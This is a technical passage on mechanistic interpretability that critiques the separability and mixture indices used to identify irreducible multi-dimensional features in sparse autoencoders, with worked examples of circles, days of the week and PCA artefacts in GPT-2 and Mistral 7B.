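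Two other measures compare pairs of inputs. Distance covariance takes the distance between every two inputs along a and along b, subtracts row and column averages from both tables of distances, and averages the products of matching entries. For the four seasons, its square is 1/16 on the original axes and zero after a 45-degree rotation, while ordinary covariance is zero both times. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) works similarly but replaces distances with similarity scores, and the researcher must choose how quickly similarity falls with distance. With suitable similarity scores, both measures are zero in the population only if the parts are independent. *Independent Component Analysis via Distance Covariance* (2013) uses this property to argue against older ICA methods, which check only some consequences of independence and can miss some forms of dependence. Neither measure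 is in bits, so neither gives the amount of information lost by treating the parts separately.

Both extend more easily to features with more than two dimensions, where a histogram quickly becomes impractical. To split a three-dimensional cloud into a one-dimensional and a two-dimensional part, a grid with 40 bins per axis would need 64,000 cells. Testing one plane at a time instead can make an inseparable cloud look separable. Suppose a feature takes the values (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) equally often. Any two coordinates are independent, since all four combinations are equally common, so each of the three coordinate planes has an index of zero. But any two coordinates determine the third, and no rotation separates the whole cloud, because its four points form a tetrahedron. Stögbauer and colleagues use a weaker version of this example to warn against adding up pairwise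 values.

### Whether independence means separate concepts

The best argument for the premise is that describing independent parts separately loses no information. With 40 bins per axis, a joint description needs 1,599 probabilities, while two separate descriptions need 78. Things with separate causes also tend to be independent, as with the two hearts. By Theis's theorem, the parts of a non-normal cloud are a property of its distribution, although the theorem allows more transformations than the index does.

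But independence depends on the text as well as the model. In a collection of articles about Norway, latitude and longitude would be strongly dependent because places further north are usually further east, and the country's shape would prevent any rotation from making them fully independent. The index would be higher than for places around the world, even if the model's weights and the meaning of each coordinate were the same. Measuring independence also doesn't show how the model uses the parts. To work out an east–west distance from longitudes, the model also needs the latitude, because a degree of longitude at 60 degrees north is half as long as at the equator. For that reason, one could reasonably call a location a single concept.

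Separate concepts can also be dependent, and restricting the data to inputs on which a cluster is active can create further dependence. Suppose two yes-or-no features are each present in half of all texts and agree 80% of the time. They share 0.28 bits on their own axes, which is the lowest value at any angle, so the index is fairly low. If they agree 95% of the time, they share 0.71 bits on their own axes but only 0.29 bits on axes rotated by 45 degrees. The index stays low, but its best axes no longer match the features. One axis measures how many of the two features are present, and the other measures which one is present when they differ. A low index is reasonable evidence that a non-normal cloud can be split, but weaker evidence that the resulting axes are the model's own. A high index does not show that the cloud is a single concept.

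Features that exclude each other are an especially important case because no rotation makes them independent, even though their cloud has two obvious parts. Stögbauer and colleagues consider points spread along the two thin arms of an L. When the arms lie along the axes, knowing coordinate a reveals which arm a point is on but almost nothing else about coordinate b, so with equally common arms the two coordinates share about 1 bit. At other angles, at least one arm is slanted, and the shared information grows without limit as the arms become thinner. Whitening makes the problem worse because the two coordinates are negatively correlated, and removing the correlation leaves the arms no longer perpendicular. The researchers call the example rather artificial and whiten their own data anyway. But it is quite realistic for sparse features, because two features that are never active together and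 are stored in perpendicular directions form exactly this L.

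## Splitting a cluster into parts that do not occur together

An L-shaped cloud is hard to split using the separability index, even though the split is obvious in a plot because each arm is a straight line. The mixture condition tests whether many of a cluster's points lie on one line inside the plane. If they do, only one number varies among them, and the line is probably a simpler feature. Engels and colleagues expect a true two-dimensional feature to spread through its plane without concentrating in any region. The condition applies to points rather than latents because two latents that never fire together may only be covering different parts of one feature.

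### The mixture index

Noisy activations never lie exactly on a line, so Engels and colleagues measure how many of them lie in a narrow band around one. The mixture index is

M(f) = max P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] )

where the maximum runs over every direction v and every constant c, and P is the probability over inputs on which the feature is active. In two dimensions, v and c define the line on which v · f + c = 0. If v has length one, |v · f + c| is a point's distance from that line, and the square root is the root mean square (RMS) of all these distances. The researchers set ε to 0.1, so a point counts as inside the band if it is less than a tenth of the RMS distance from the line.

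The four seasons, at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), make a simple example. The line through the first two points is 1.41 from each of the other two. The mean squared distance is (0 + 0 + 2 + 2)/4 = 1, so the band extends 0.1 to either side of the line. It contains two of the four points, and no band contains three, so the index is 50%.

Doubling the size of the cloud doubles the width of the band and leaves the index unchanged. Moving the line away from the middle of the cloud also widens the band, because the average distance to the line grows. This favours bands near the edge, but if the line is far outside the cloud, the band contains no points, because every point is at nearly the same distance from the line and none is within a tenth of that distance.

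In three dimensions the line becomes a plane, and the band becomes a slab around it. Engels and colleagues avoid this case by projecting each cluster onto pairs of neighbouring principal components (1 and 2, 2 and 3, and so on up to 4 and 5) and averaging the index over the projections. Every band in a projection corresponds to a slab in the full cloud containing the same points. The full cloud's index is therefore at least as high as the highest index among the projections, so averaging makes a cluster look less like a mixture than it is.

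### Searching for the best band

The difficult part is finding the maximum. Gradient descent improves a line by small adjustments, but a small adjustment usually leaves the number of points in the band unchanged, which gives the method nothing to follow. Engels and colleagues therefore soften the edge of the band. If u is a point's distance from the line divided by the RMS distance, the point contributes

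σ((ε − u)/T), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

instead of 1 or 0. The temperature T controls how soft the edge is. At T = 1, a point on the line contributes 0.52 and a point at u = 1 still contributes 0.29, so distant points also influence the line. At T = 0.01, a point on the line contributes almost exactly 1, and a point at u = 0.2 contributes almost nothing. The researchers lower T steadily from 1 to 0 over 10,000 steps, using all the points at every step, and then count the points in the final band with a hard edge. This took about a minute for each of their synthetic clouds.

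The final count comes from an actual band, so it can't exceed the true maximum for the sample, but it will be too low if the search picks the wrong line. One of the synthetic clouds gives slight evidence that this happens. It scored 7.94% and appears to be normally distributed, for which the theoretical value is 7.97%. A search that found the fullest band would normally return slightly more than the theoretical value, because chance makes some bands in any sample fuller than expected. The shortfall is negligible here, and larger ones are easy to check for in two dimensions by trying 1,000 angles and sliding the band across the cloud at each.

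### Scores for known shapes

For simple shapes, the index can be calculated from geometry. The table gives separate results for bands through the centre and bands placed anywhere, as well as the result for a band with a tenth of the usual ε.

| Cloud | Best band through the centre, ε = 0.1 | Mixture index, ε = 0.1 | Mixture index, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cloud | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
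| Evenly filled disc | 6.4% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Evenly filled circle (outline only) | 4.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% |
| Twelve equally common months, each a single point on a circle | 16.7% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| Seven equally common days, each a single point on a circle | 14.3% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Four seasons at the corners of a square | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

For a normally distributed cloud of points, the score is the probability that a normally distributed number lies within 0.1 standard deviations of its mean. Stretching the cloud does not change the score, because the RMS distance stretches by the same factor.

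The circle scores nearly three times as high as a shapeless blob, although no part of it is straight. If its radius is 1, the RMS distance of its points from a line through the centre is 0.71, so a band centred on that line extends 0.071 to either side and contains (2/π) arcsin(0.071), or 4.5%, of the points. The best band lies near the rim, where the circle runs almost parallel to it. This band covers distances from 0.77 to 1 on one side of the centre and contains arccos(0.77)/π, or about 22%, of the points.

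For the seven days, the best band passes through any two corners of the heptagon and contains 2/7 of the points. Three neighbouring corners would need a band 0.38 wide, but a band in that position is only 0.22 wide. If ε were 0.18 instead of 0.1, a third day would fit and the score would rise to 3/7, or 43%.

A score therefore has to be compared with the value expected for a particular shape. A score of 25% would be remarkable for a blob but is close to the expected value for a ring. Engels and colleagues' labels show how hard the scores are to interpret. In a caption, they describe a synthetic cloud with a score of 17.8% as unlikely to be a mixture. It is probably a slightly noisy ring, since its best band lies at one edge and its separability index is 2.68 bits. In the same caption, they label another synthetic cloud, which scored 25.9%, as irreducible in one place and likely to be a mixture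 in another.

The real days-of-the-week cloud from GPT-2 scored 47.5%, well above both. Engels and colleagues still count it as a good candidate for an irreducible feature because typical clusters in the same SAE scored higher. That comparison is reasonable for ranking clusters, but it doesn't show that the days spread through their plane. The score is much higher than the 28.6% for seven ideal points, and the researchers don't explain why. Unequal frequencies are unlikely to be the whole reason, since two days would have to account for almost half of all mentions. The cloud has points on both sides of its best band, so the band probably passes near the centre, where it would contain weakly active points from every day.

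The rim bands point to a possible flaw in the index. The SAE's latents are all zero when a feature is inactive, so a one-dimensional feature should lie on a line through zero. A line along the rim of a circle does not pass through zero, so it can't be read as "one feature is active and the other is not". If zero projects to the centre of the ring, as the cone shape suggests, the first column of the table is a better test of non-co-occurrence. On that test, a ring scores lower than a blob, and seven points score 1/7, the share of a single day.

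### Features with finitely many values

The exact mixture condition has no tolerance ε, so any feature whose values are finitely many points in a plane meets it, unless the points all lie on one line. For example, 1,000 equally common values would form a mixture, with w = 0.002 for a line through two of them. Any sample of activations is also finite, so no experiment could classify a cloud as irreducible under the exact condition without assuming something about the values between the sampled points.

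Only the softened index allows the days of the week to count as irreducible. It scores them by the share of points inside the best band, which is 28.6%, not far above the value for a continuous circle. The objection doesn't disappear, though, because as ε shrinks, the scores of continuous shapes fall towards zero while the score of the seven points stays the same. The reason for grouping the days with the circle therefore depends on the band's width. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their relaxed measures return a "possibly subjective" degree of reducibility.

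A better argument against splitting the days along such a line is that the lines through all 21 pairs of the seven corners contain equally many points. The cloud therefore gives no more reason to choose a "Monday and Tuesday" feature than a "Monday and Friday" feature, and neither would usefully describe what the model represents. An L-shaped cloud has only two good lines, and each contains many different values of one quantity. It would help to report how many different bands come close to the maximum, just as the whole mutual information curve is more informative than its lowest point.

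### Evidence of continuity

If the model also used positions between the days, the ring would be closer to a continuous circle and the objection would be much weaker. As evidence for such positions, Engels and colleagues report that "very early" and "very late" phrases are shifted in Mistral 7B. They projected the phrases' activation vectors at layer 30 onto the two leading principal components of the seven day names, and phrases with "morning" and "evening" gave similar results. They note that their definitions don't require continuity, but say that it would lower the mixture index and strengthen their impression that the circle represents time.

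They plotted these points without recomputing the index, but small shifts would not lower it. Suppose each day has three equally common positions, with the early and late versions shifted by the same angle in opposite directions. The band through two neighbouring days contains all six of their positions until the shift reaches about 15 degrees, so the score stays at 28.6%. At 17 degrees, the 21 positions are evenly spaced and the score falls to 24%. The largest shift that Gupta and colleagues measured in Llama-3.1-8B was 6.3 degrees. If the shifts in Mistral 7B are similar, the continuity experiment does not change the index.

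The clusters that Engels and colleagues found in layer 8 of Mistral 7B contain another kind of intermediate point. The word "weekend" falls between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" falls between December and January. These points come from ordinary text rather than from phrases written for the experiment, and they lie well away from the named days and months. But separate features for each day or month would also produce them. If "weekend" activated a Saturday feature and a Sunday feature at half strength each, the sum would lie midway between the two days at 90% of the ring's radius, which would be hard to tell from a point on the ring. Two features active together like this would not be a mixture in the prose sense either.

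### Unions of subspaces

A cloud of points made up of several lines or planes is familiar in computer vision. *Sparse Subspace Clustering* (Elhamifar and Vidal, 2012) explains that the paths of points on a rigid moving object in a video lie in a low-dimensional subspace, so a scene with several objects gives a union of subspaces. Subspace clustering aims to recover the number of subspaces, their dimensions and which data points belong to each. Clustering by distance doesn't work well here because two points in the same subspace can be far apart.

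An older method, random sample consensus (RANSAC), closely resembles the search for a full band. It fits a subspace of d dimensions to d randomly chosen points, repeats this until enough other points lie close to the subspace, then removes those points and starts again on the rest. The mixture index corresponds to the first round of this process. RANSAC uses the same d for every subspace, and the user must know d in advance, even though it is what researchers want to learn about the cluster. If the cone of days were projected onto the plane of the ring, RANSAC would find seven lines through zero with d = 1 and a single plane with d = 2.

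Elhamifar and Vidal's own method doesn't need the dimensions. It rebuilds each data point yᵢ as a weighted sum of the other points:

yᵢ = c₁y₁ + c₂y₂ + … , with cᵢ = 0

Among the possible sets of weights, the method chooses the one with the smallest total |c₁| + |c₂| + … . This favours sums with few terms, and under suitable conditions the points with nonzero weights all come from the same subspace as yᵢ. The method then links each point to the points used to rebuild it and divides the resulting graph into strongly connected groups.

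If the seven days form a ring with one point per day, all at the same distance from the centre, the combination with the smallest total weight that rebuilds Monday is −0.55 times Thursday plus −0.55 times Friday, the two days on the opposite side. Ignoring signs, its weights add up to 1.11, compared with 1.60 for Tuesday and Sunday. This links Monday to Thursday and Friday. Every other day is likewise linked to the two days opposite it, so all seven join into a single two-dimensional subspace. But if the data contain several Mondays of different strengths, a Monday can be rebuilt from a stronger Monday with a weight below 1. Even the strongest Monday needs a weight only slightly above 1 if another is almost as strong. Without noise, the links then stay within each day, and the method returns seven one-dimensional subspaces.

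## Where the two criteria disagree

The separability criterion fails to identify a one-hot code for dog breeds as several features, because only one breed can be active at a time and the coordinates are therefore dependent. The mixture criterion identifies that case but misses latitude and longitude, because places are spread over the whole map. Separability does detect that second case, so Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible only if both splits fail. This rule works well for the paper's own examples, but less well for some pairs of features that are probably common in language models, where a wrong split can score better than the right one on both criteria.

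### Seven kinds of cloud

The table gives exact values for noiseless clouds, so they contain no error from binning or small samples. They assume that the three breeds are equally common and that latitude and longitude are independent and uniformly distributed. The parent and child are features such as "food" and "potatoes". The child is active on 30% of the inputs where the parent is active and on no others, and their strengths vary independently.

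| Cloud | Separability index | Mixture index | Verdicts | What one would want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cloud | 0 bits | 8.0% | Separable, not a mixture | Depends on what it encodes |
| One-hot code for three breeds | 0.92 bits | 66.7% | Not separable, a mixture | Three features |
| Continuous circle | Infinite | 21.9% | Neither | One feature |
| Seven points on a circle | 1.95 bits | 28.6% | Not separable; a mixture by the exact formula, but only weakly by the index | One feature if the model uses the order of the days, otherwise seven |
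| Latitude and longitude | 0 bits | 10.6% | Separable, not a mixture | Two features |
| Parent and child | 0 bits | 70% | Separable and a mixture | Two features |
| Two features with a shared intensity | 1 bit | 50% | Not separable, a mixture | Two features, but not the two that the scores suggest |

Latitude and longitude show why independence is useful in addition to non-co-occurrence. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) point out in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that two features can't be disentangled if they are active on exactly the same inputs. Their argument concerns sparse dictionaries such as SAEs, which need inputs on which one feature is active without the other. The separability index doesn't need such inputs and can find the map's two axes from the values alone, as long as the values are not normally distributed.

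### Parent and child concepts

Hierarchies of this kind seem to be very common. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts. In one SAE with 131,072 latents, they found 114,762 parent–child pairs by comparing when latents fire. Some pairs form longer chains, such as from food to potatoes to hash browns, or from music to jazz to John Coltrane.

Both criteria correctly split such a pair, but the mixture criterion does so for an odd reason. The child's value is zero on 70% of the points, which satisfies the formula just as a date with an optional time of day would, even though the two features are active together on the other 30%.

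Excluding inactive inputs helps in this case. If the parent is active on 10% of all inputs and the child on 3%, their on-off patterns share 0.11 bits of mutual information. Among the inputs where at least one is active, the parent is always active, so this mutual information falls to zero.

The directions are less certain than the split. Let z₁ and a₁ be the parent's strength and direction, and z₂ and a₂ the child's. For any λ of zero or more,

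z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁)

With λ = 0.5, food at strength 1 and potatoes at strength 0.8 become food at strength 1.4 and a different potato direction at strength 0.8. Both descriptions give the same vector, with the same features active on the same inputs. Peng and colleagues conclude that the directions are not unique in this setting, although the firing patterns are. The separability index still gives a single description, because it compares only perpendicular axes and selects the parts that depend least on each other. If texts about potatoes also tend to be more strongly about food, that description may not match the one the model uses.

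### Two features with a shared intensity

Suppose a network stores whether a review is positive or negative along one axis and whether it is formal or informal along a perpendicular axis, each as +1 or −1. If all four combinations are equally common, the points lie at the corners of a square, and the separability index is zero along these two axes.

Suppose the network multiplies both values by an intensity r that varies from text to text, such as how clearly the text is a review. The points then lie at (±r, ±r), along the two diagonals. On the original axes, the size of one coordinate gives the exact size of the other, so their mutual information is infinite. After a 45-degree rotation, the diagonals become the axes, and one coordinate is zero whenever the other isn't. The mutual information is then 1 bit, the lowest value at any angle. The mixture index also selects a diagonal, which contains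 half of the points. Both scores therefore suggest one feature for reviews that are "positive and formal" or "negative and informal", and another for the other two combinations.

Olah's account of intensity in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* implies that r shouldn't count as a link between sentiment and formality. Dividing each point by its distance from zero removes r and restores the square. This correction works only if that distance has no meaning of its own, so it can't be used on a flat map of latitude and longitude.

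### Two independent features that look dependent

Excluding inactive inputs can also create dependence between features. Suppose two independent features are each on (1) for 10% of inputs and off (0) for the rest.

| First feature | Second feature | Share of all inputs | Share of inputs with at least one active |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 9% | 47.4% |
| Off | On | 9% | 47.4% |
| On | On | 1% | 5.3% |
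| Off | Off | 81% | Excluded |

Over all inputs, the mutual information is zero. Among the remaining 19%, however, an input without the first feature must have the second, since otherwise it would have been excluded. Statisticians call this selection effect Berkson's paradox. Each feature is now on for 52.6% of the inputs. If the two were independent at that rate, either single-feature point would have probability 0.526 × 0.474. Its actual probability is 1.9 times that, while the probability of both being on is only 0.19 times its expected value. Along the true axes, the mutual information is therefore

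0.947 log₂ 1.9 + 0.053 log₂ 0.19 = 0.75 bits

The three points are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). After a 45-degree rotation, one coordinate is 0.71 for both single-feature points and 1.41 for the third, so it shows how many features are on. The other coordinate is 0.71, −0.71 or 0, which identifies the point completely. The mutual information therefore equals the whole uncertainty about the first coordinate:

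0.947 log₂ (1/0.947) + 0.053 log₂ (1/0.053) = 0.30 bits

This is the minimum over all angles. The best band for the mixture index lies along the line through (1, 0) and (0, 1), which contains 94.7% of the points. Both scores therefore correctly suggest that the cloud is reducible, but neither finds the two features. The separability index splits the cloud into "how many" and "which one", and the mixture index picks out the inputs with exactly one feature.

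The problem gets worse for rarer features. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, the true axes give 0.96 bits, the 45-degree axes give 0.05 bits, and the misleading line contains 99.5% of the points. The true axes give the lower value only if each feature is active on more than about 23% of inputs, far more often than one would expect of a sparse feature.

Both indices usually find the true axes when activation strengths vary enough. Suppose each active feature has a strength drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5, independently of the other feature. The single-feature points then spread out into two arms. The mutual information along the true axes stays at 0.75 bits because the strengths add no dependence. Every other angle gives an infinite value in theory, as with the L-shaped cloud. The band around the line through (1, 0) and (0, 1) now contains only about 7% of the points, while a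 band along either arm contains 47.4%. But if the strengths vary by only a few per cent, the 40 by 40 grid may be too coarse to show the difference, and 45 degrees can still give the lowest estimate.

Even with the correct axes, the scores are hard to interpret. The separability index is above the informal standard of 0.5 bits, and the mixture index is almost the same as the 47.5% for the days of the week in GPT-2.

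Two simple checks test for this selection effect. The first recalculates the separability index with the inactive inputs included, which gives zero along the true axes for this pair. This can't replace the usual calculation, because including the inactive inputs would make latitude and longitude look dependent. The second check allows only lines through zero in the mixture index. For the on-off version, the two best lines are then the true axes, with 47.4% of the points on each.

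### Scores without cut-offs

Engels and colleagues demonstrate both indices on four synthetic clouds, labelled a to d. The last column of the table gives the separability index times one minus the mixture index, the product they use to rank clusters from GPT-2.

| Cloud | Separability index | Mixture index | Description in the captions | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.37 bits | 63.96% | Reducible: likely a mixture, "medium" mutual information | 0.13 |
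| b | 2.68 bits | 17.84% | Irreducible: unlikely to be a mixture or separable | 2.20 |
| c | 0.12 bits | 7.94% | Reducible: unlikely to be a mixture, likely separable | 0.11 |
| d | 0.25 bits | 25.90% | "Irreducible" in one caption; likely a mixture and likely separable in another | 0.19 |

Cloud d is probably both separable and a mixture, which would make it reducible, so the word "irreducible" is presumably a mistake. Cloud c's score may be entirely an artefact, since the histogram's bias alone would account for it in a sample of about 10,000 points.

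The paper gives no cut-off for either index. Judging by its captions, a cluster goes from unlikely to likely to be a mixture somewhere between 17.84% and 25.90% on the mixture index. A perfect circle falls inside that range, and both the seven ideal days and the real ones lie above it. By that standard, the paper's main example would be classified as a mixture.

Ranking by the product needs no cut-off, and Engels and colleagues describe it as only one of many possible rankings. But it is not equivalent to the definition, because a high score on one criterion can make up for a poor one on the other. A cloud with 3 bits and a mixture index of 70% gets 0.90, while one with 1 bit and an index of 20% gets 0.80. The first ranks higher even though most of its points lie in one narrow band. Reporting both scores for each cluster would be more informative, along with the values for a normal cloud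 and a circle with the same number of points.

### Whether failing both splits is enough

The argument for the rule is that parts of a cluster are separate features if they are independent or do not occur together, and that any cluster of several simpler features would show one of these patterns. A cluster that shows neither would therefore be a single feature. The rule is strict because either pattern is enough to disqualify a cluster, and this suits a paper meant to show that irreducible features exist at all. However, each step of the argument is open to objection.

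Independent parts are not necessarily separate features. The separability criterion counts a round normal cloud as two features because its two coordinates are independent. Olah suggests asking whether a multidimensional feature has a privileged basis, meaning a set of one-dimensional features that describes it most naturally. The cloud has no such basis in its statistics, which would, if anything, be a reason to treat it as one feature.

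Parts that do not occur together can be pieces of one feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* uses the word "shattering" for latents that divide one continuous shape among themselves and rarely fire on the same inputs. Shattering can change the point cloud itself. Suppose an SAE covers a continuous circle with four latents at right angles and lets only the strongest one fire. It moves each point onto the nearest of the four directions, so the rebuilt cloud is a cross. The cross has a mixture index of 50%, compared with 21.9% for the circle, and a separability index of 1 bit. The two features with a shared intensity have exactly the same scores, but here the model has one circular feature.

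Separate features can also fail both splits. In many places, temperature over the year roughly follows day length with a delay of several weeks. If a network stored the two quantities along perpendicular directions, the dates of the year would trace out an ellipse. An ellipse has the same mixture index as a circle, and without noise its separability index is also infinite, so this pair would count as irreducible. The same points would represent a single quantity, the time of year, if the later layers used the position on the ellipse, but two separate quantities if one part of the model used temperature and another used day length.

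The argument also assumes that the point cloud shows the model's features accurately. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an SAE that uses fewer latents per input than there are active features can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing one feature's direction into another's latent. This can happen even if the features are uncorrelated, as long as they are active together on some of the affected inputs. For anti-correlated features, the mixing is negative. In the example of two independent features with varying strengths, positive mixing would tilt the two arms towards each other. No rotation could then line up both arms with the axes, so the separability index would be higher than it should be given the model's activations.

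## Finding candidate clusters in a sparse autoencoder

Researchers need a cluster to test before they can compute the two indices. An SAE with 25,000 latents contains about 10²⁷ possible groups of seven, far too many to try. To narrow the search, Engels and colleagues argue from sparsity that an SAE should cover a two-dimensional feature with many latents that have similar directions. An algorithm that groups similar directions should then find the feature.

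### Why a circle attracts many latents

Suppose the activation vectors lie on a circle of radius 1. If the SAE had only two latents for the circle's plane, it would need both of them for nearly every point. (If many points needed only one, they would lie on a line and the feature would be a mixture.) Using both raises the sparsity penalty, and the SAE can lower it by pointing extra latents at other parts of the circle. With evenly spaced latents, the penalty is highest for a point halfway between two neighbours. If the neighbours are an angle α apart, their strengths at that point add up to 1/cos(α/2), compared with 1 for a point that lies in one latent's direction.

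| Latents on the circle | Angle between neighbours | Cosine similarity of neighbours | Highest total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 0 | 1.41 |
| 7 | 51° | 0.62 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 36° | 0.81 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 18° | 0.95 | 1.01 |

The benefit of each additional latent shrinks quickly, so a circle that is rarely active may get only a few latents. Engels and colleagues therefore limit their claim to SAEs that are large enough and features that are active often enough.

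They also trained small SAEs on a single circle. With two latents, both fired on every point, and the SAE relied on its constant vector to centre the circle because latents can't fire with negative strength. With ten latents, the directions spread out around the circle and only some fired on each point.

Separate features that are often active together create the same incentive, as with the fourth latent in the earlier three-latent example. A group of similar directions is therefore only a candidate for an irreducible feature.

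### The steps of the search

The search has four steps:

1. Group the latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions.
2. Rebuild a large set of activation vectors from the cluster's latents alone, dropping the inputs on which none of them fires.
3. Project the rebuilt vectors onto the four pairs of neighbouring principal components, or onto fewer if the cluster has too few latents.
4. Compute both indices in each plane, average each index over the planes, and rank the clusters by the separability index times one minus the mixture index.

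In its simplest form, step 1 links every pair of latents whose cosine similarity is at or above a threshold and treats each connected group as a cluster. Two latents can share a cluster without being similar. On the heptagon, Monday and Thursday have a cosine similarity of −0.90, but they are connected through Tuesday and Wednesday. With a threshold of 0.5, a flat ring of evenly spaced latents needs at least six latents to form one cluster. With five, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.31, so every latent ends up alone.

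Engels and colleagues argue that the resulting clusters span nearly perpendicular subspaces, as their superposition hypothesis requires, but this is only loosely true. A threshold of 0.5 allows directions in different clusters to be as little as 60 degrees apart. The rule also doesn't link opposite directions, so two latents on the same line through zero can end up in different clusters.

Step 2 removes interference from other features but keeps any distortion the SAE introduces, such as turning a circle into a cross. Researchers could instead project the original activation vectors onto the subspace that the cluster's directions span. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* compares the two approaches for days and colours, using three latents for each, and finds that projection reproduces the continuous shape more faithfully. But projection also picks up any other features that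 contribute to that subspace.

### A test with known circles

To check the method on data with a known answer, Engels and colleagues placed two circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space. Each data point was equally likely to come from either circle. They trained an SAE with 64 latents on these points, and almost every latent that still fired after training lay in one of the two planes. Spectral clustering, which groups items using all their pairwise similarities, then separated the latents exactly by plane. Rebuilding the points from each cluster recovered the original circles almost perfectly.

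This shows that the method works under favourable conditions. The researchers set the algorithm to find two clusters, the circles were never active together, and there was plenty of room for both. The data also contained no one-dimensional features, so the test could not measure how often the method finds a ring where none exists.

### Results for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

The results for real models date from 2024. For GPT-2, the researchers applied spectral clustering to an existing SAE. This method was difficult to run on the much larger SAE they had trained for Mistral 7B, so they instead linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours and removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5.

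| | GPT-2 small, layer 7 | Mistral 7B, layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | About 25,000 | 65,536 |
| Clusters | 1,000 (number set in advance) | About 2,700, with 2 to 1,000 latents each |
| Clusters inspected by eye | About 500 | About 2,000 |
| Rings found | Days, months, years of the 20th century | Days, months |

They found no other clusters in Mistral 7B that were both obviously interesting and clearly irreducible.

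For GPT-2, they found the three rings by eye and then checked how the rings ranked by score among 1,000 clusters. Days ranked 9th, months 28th and years 15th. If the scores were unrelated to the rings, the chance of all three ranking in the top 28 would be about 1 in 50,000. The scores are therefore informative, although both indices favour rings by design.

It is much less clear what the other high-ranking clusters are. They make up at least 25 of the top 28, and eight of them rank above the days. Engels and colleagues coloured the points in the leading clusters by the current token and by the next one. Every cluster showed clear patterns for the current token, and two (one for the word "such" and one for the letter B) also showed some grouping by the next token. The researchers say they don't know why they found so few interpretable features. They may have failed to interpret some high-scoring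 clusters, most such features may have more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or there may be few to find.

The ranking also depends on how one combines the two indices. In a footnote, the researchers sort the clusters by each index separately and score each cluster by the smaller of its two position numbers. Days then rank 8th and years 12th, but months fall to 105th. If position 1 is the best, months can't have been higher than 53rd on either list, because at most two clusters can have the same score.

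### Sensitivity to the threshold

For Mistral 7B, the researchers varied the threshold and the number of neighbours and checked whether the days cluster still appeared. They measured this with Jaccard similarity, the number of latents two clusters share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. All the latents merged into one cluster at low thresholds and separated into single latents at high ones. The days cluster appeared in between, over a range that the researchers call reasonably stable.

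Changing the number of neighbours made little difference. This is mildly reassuring, because linking each latent to only its two nearest neighbours could break up a ring. If an SAE had three almost identical latents for each day, for example, each would link only to the other two for that day.

However, the comparison used a days cluster that the method had produced, so it measures stability and not correctness. It also covers only one feature, and a threshold that suits the days may be too strict for a feature with fewer latents. Researchers can't tune the threshold for a feature they don't yet know about.

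### What averaging over planes can miss

Averaging mixes the score for the ring's plane, usually components 2 and 3, with the scores for up to three other planes. If a cluster had a separability index of 2 bits in the ring's plane and 0.2 bits in each of the other three, its average would be 0.65 bits. A cluster with an unremarkable 0.7 bits in every plane would score higher.

The first five components form ten pairs, and the method tests only the four adjacent ones. A perfect circle varies equally along both of its axes, so PCA normally places those axes next to each other. If the circle is stretched, an unrelated component can fall between them.

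The search also puts features with more than two dimensions at a disadvantage. A hollow sphere is no more reducible than a circle, but its projection onto any plane is a filled disc that is denser near the edge. The two coordinates of that projection share only 0.79 bits of mutual information, and its mixture index is 10.6%, so its product score is 0.71. A noiseless circle scores about 2.0 in its own plane with the 40 by 40 grid. The search may therefore have found mostly rings because it scores them highest.

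### Shapes that PCA can produce by itself

PCA uses only the variances and correlations in the data, which can be the same for very different clouds of points. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, illustrate this with a Gaussian cloud, several Gaussian clouds together and a line drawing of a dinosaur, all with identical principal components. Their article comments on work by Shinn, who showed that PCA finds waves in data made of smooth signals shifted in time or space, even when the data contain no waves. They warn that plotting these wave-like components against each other often gives shapes that look meaningful.

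A random walk, in which every step goes in a random direction, shows how this happens. According to *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018), the position along component k after t of n steps is proportional to

cos(πkt/n)

A simulation with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched this formula closely. If u = cos(πt/n), the position along component 2 is proportional to 2u² − 1, so components 1 and 2 trace a parabola. Components 2 and 3 trace a curve that passes through the same point one-sixth and five-sixths of the way through the walk. The middle two-thirds of the walk therefore appears as a closed loop around the centre, even though the walk never returned to an earlier point.

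Similar shapes can appear whenever neighbouring values are slightly more alike than distant ones. Suppose an SAE has seven latents for the seven days, with a cosine similarity of 0.6 between neighbouring days and 0.5 between all other pairs. If all days are equally common and equally strong, PCA places them at the corners of a perfect heptagon in calendar order. But the plane of the heptagon contains only 45% of the variance, and the rest lies in four other dimensions. Neither index would detect this, because both are computed only from the projected points. A ring plot is therefore much stronger evidence if the plane contains nearly all of the variance left after removing intensity.

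Of the three rings in GPT-2, the ring of years is the most open to this objection, because the 20th century does not repeat and PCA would produce roughly the same ordered curve from any smooth sequence. Days and months do repeat, so a ring that closes between Sunday and Monday reflects the calendar.

### What a calibrated search would add

The search has no null distribution, which would give the range of scores expected from clusters that contain no multi-dimensional feature. With 1,000 clusters, some will score highly by chance, and bias in the mutual information estimate makes this more likely for clusters with few points.

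One way to build a null distribution is to shuffle each latent's activation strengths among the inputs, independently of the other latents. This preserves the latents' directions and how often each one fires, but removes any relationship between them. Researchers would then repeat every later step on the shuffled data, including dropping the inputs on which nothing fires, so that any dependence this selection creates also affects the null scores. If 40 of the 1,000 clusters beat a score that only 1% of shuffled clusters reach, chance would account for about 10 of them.

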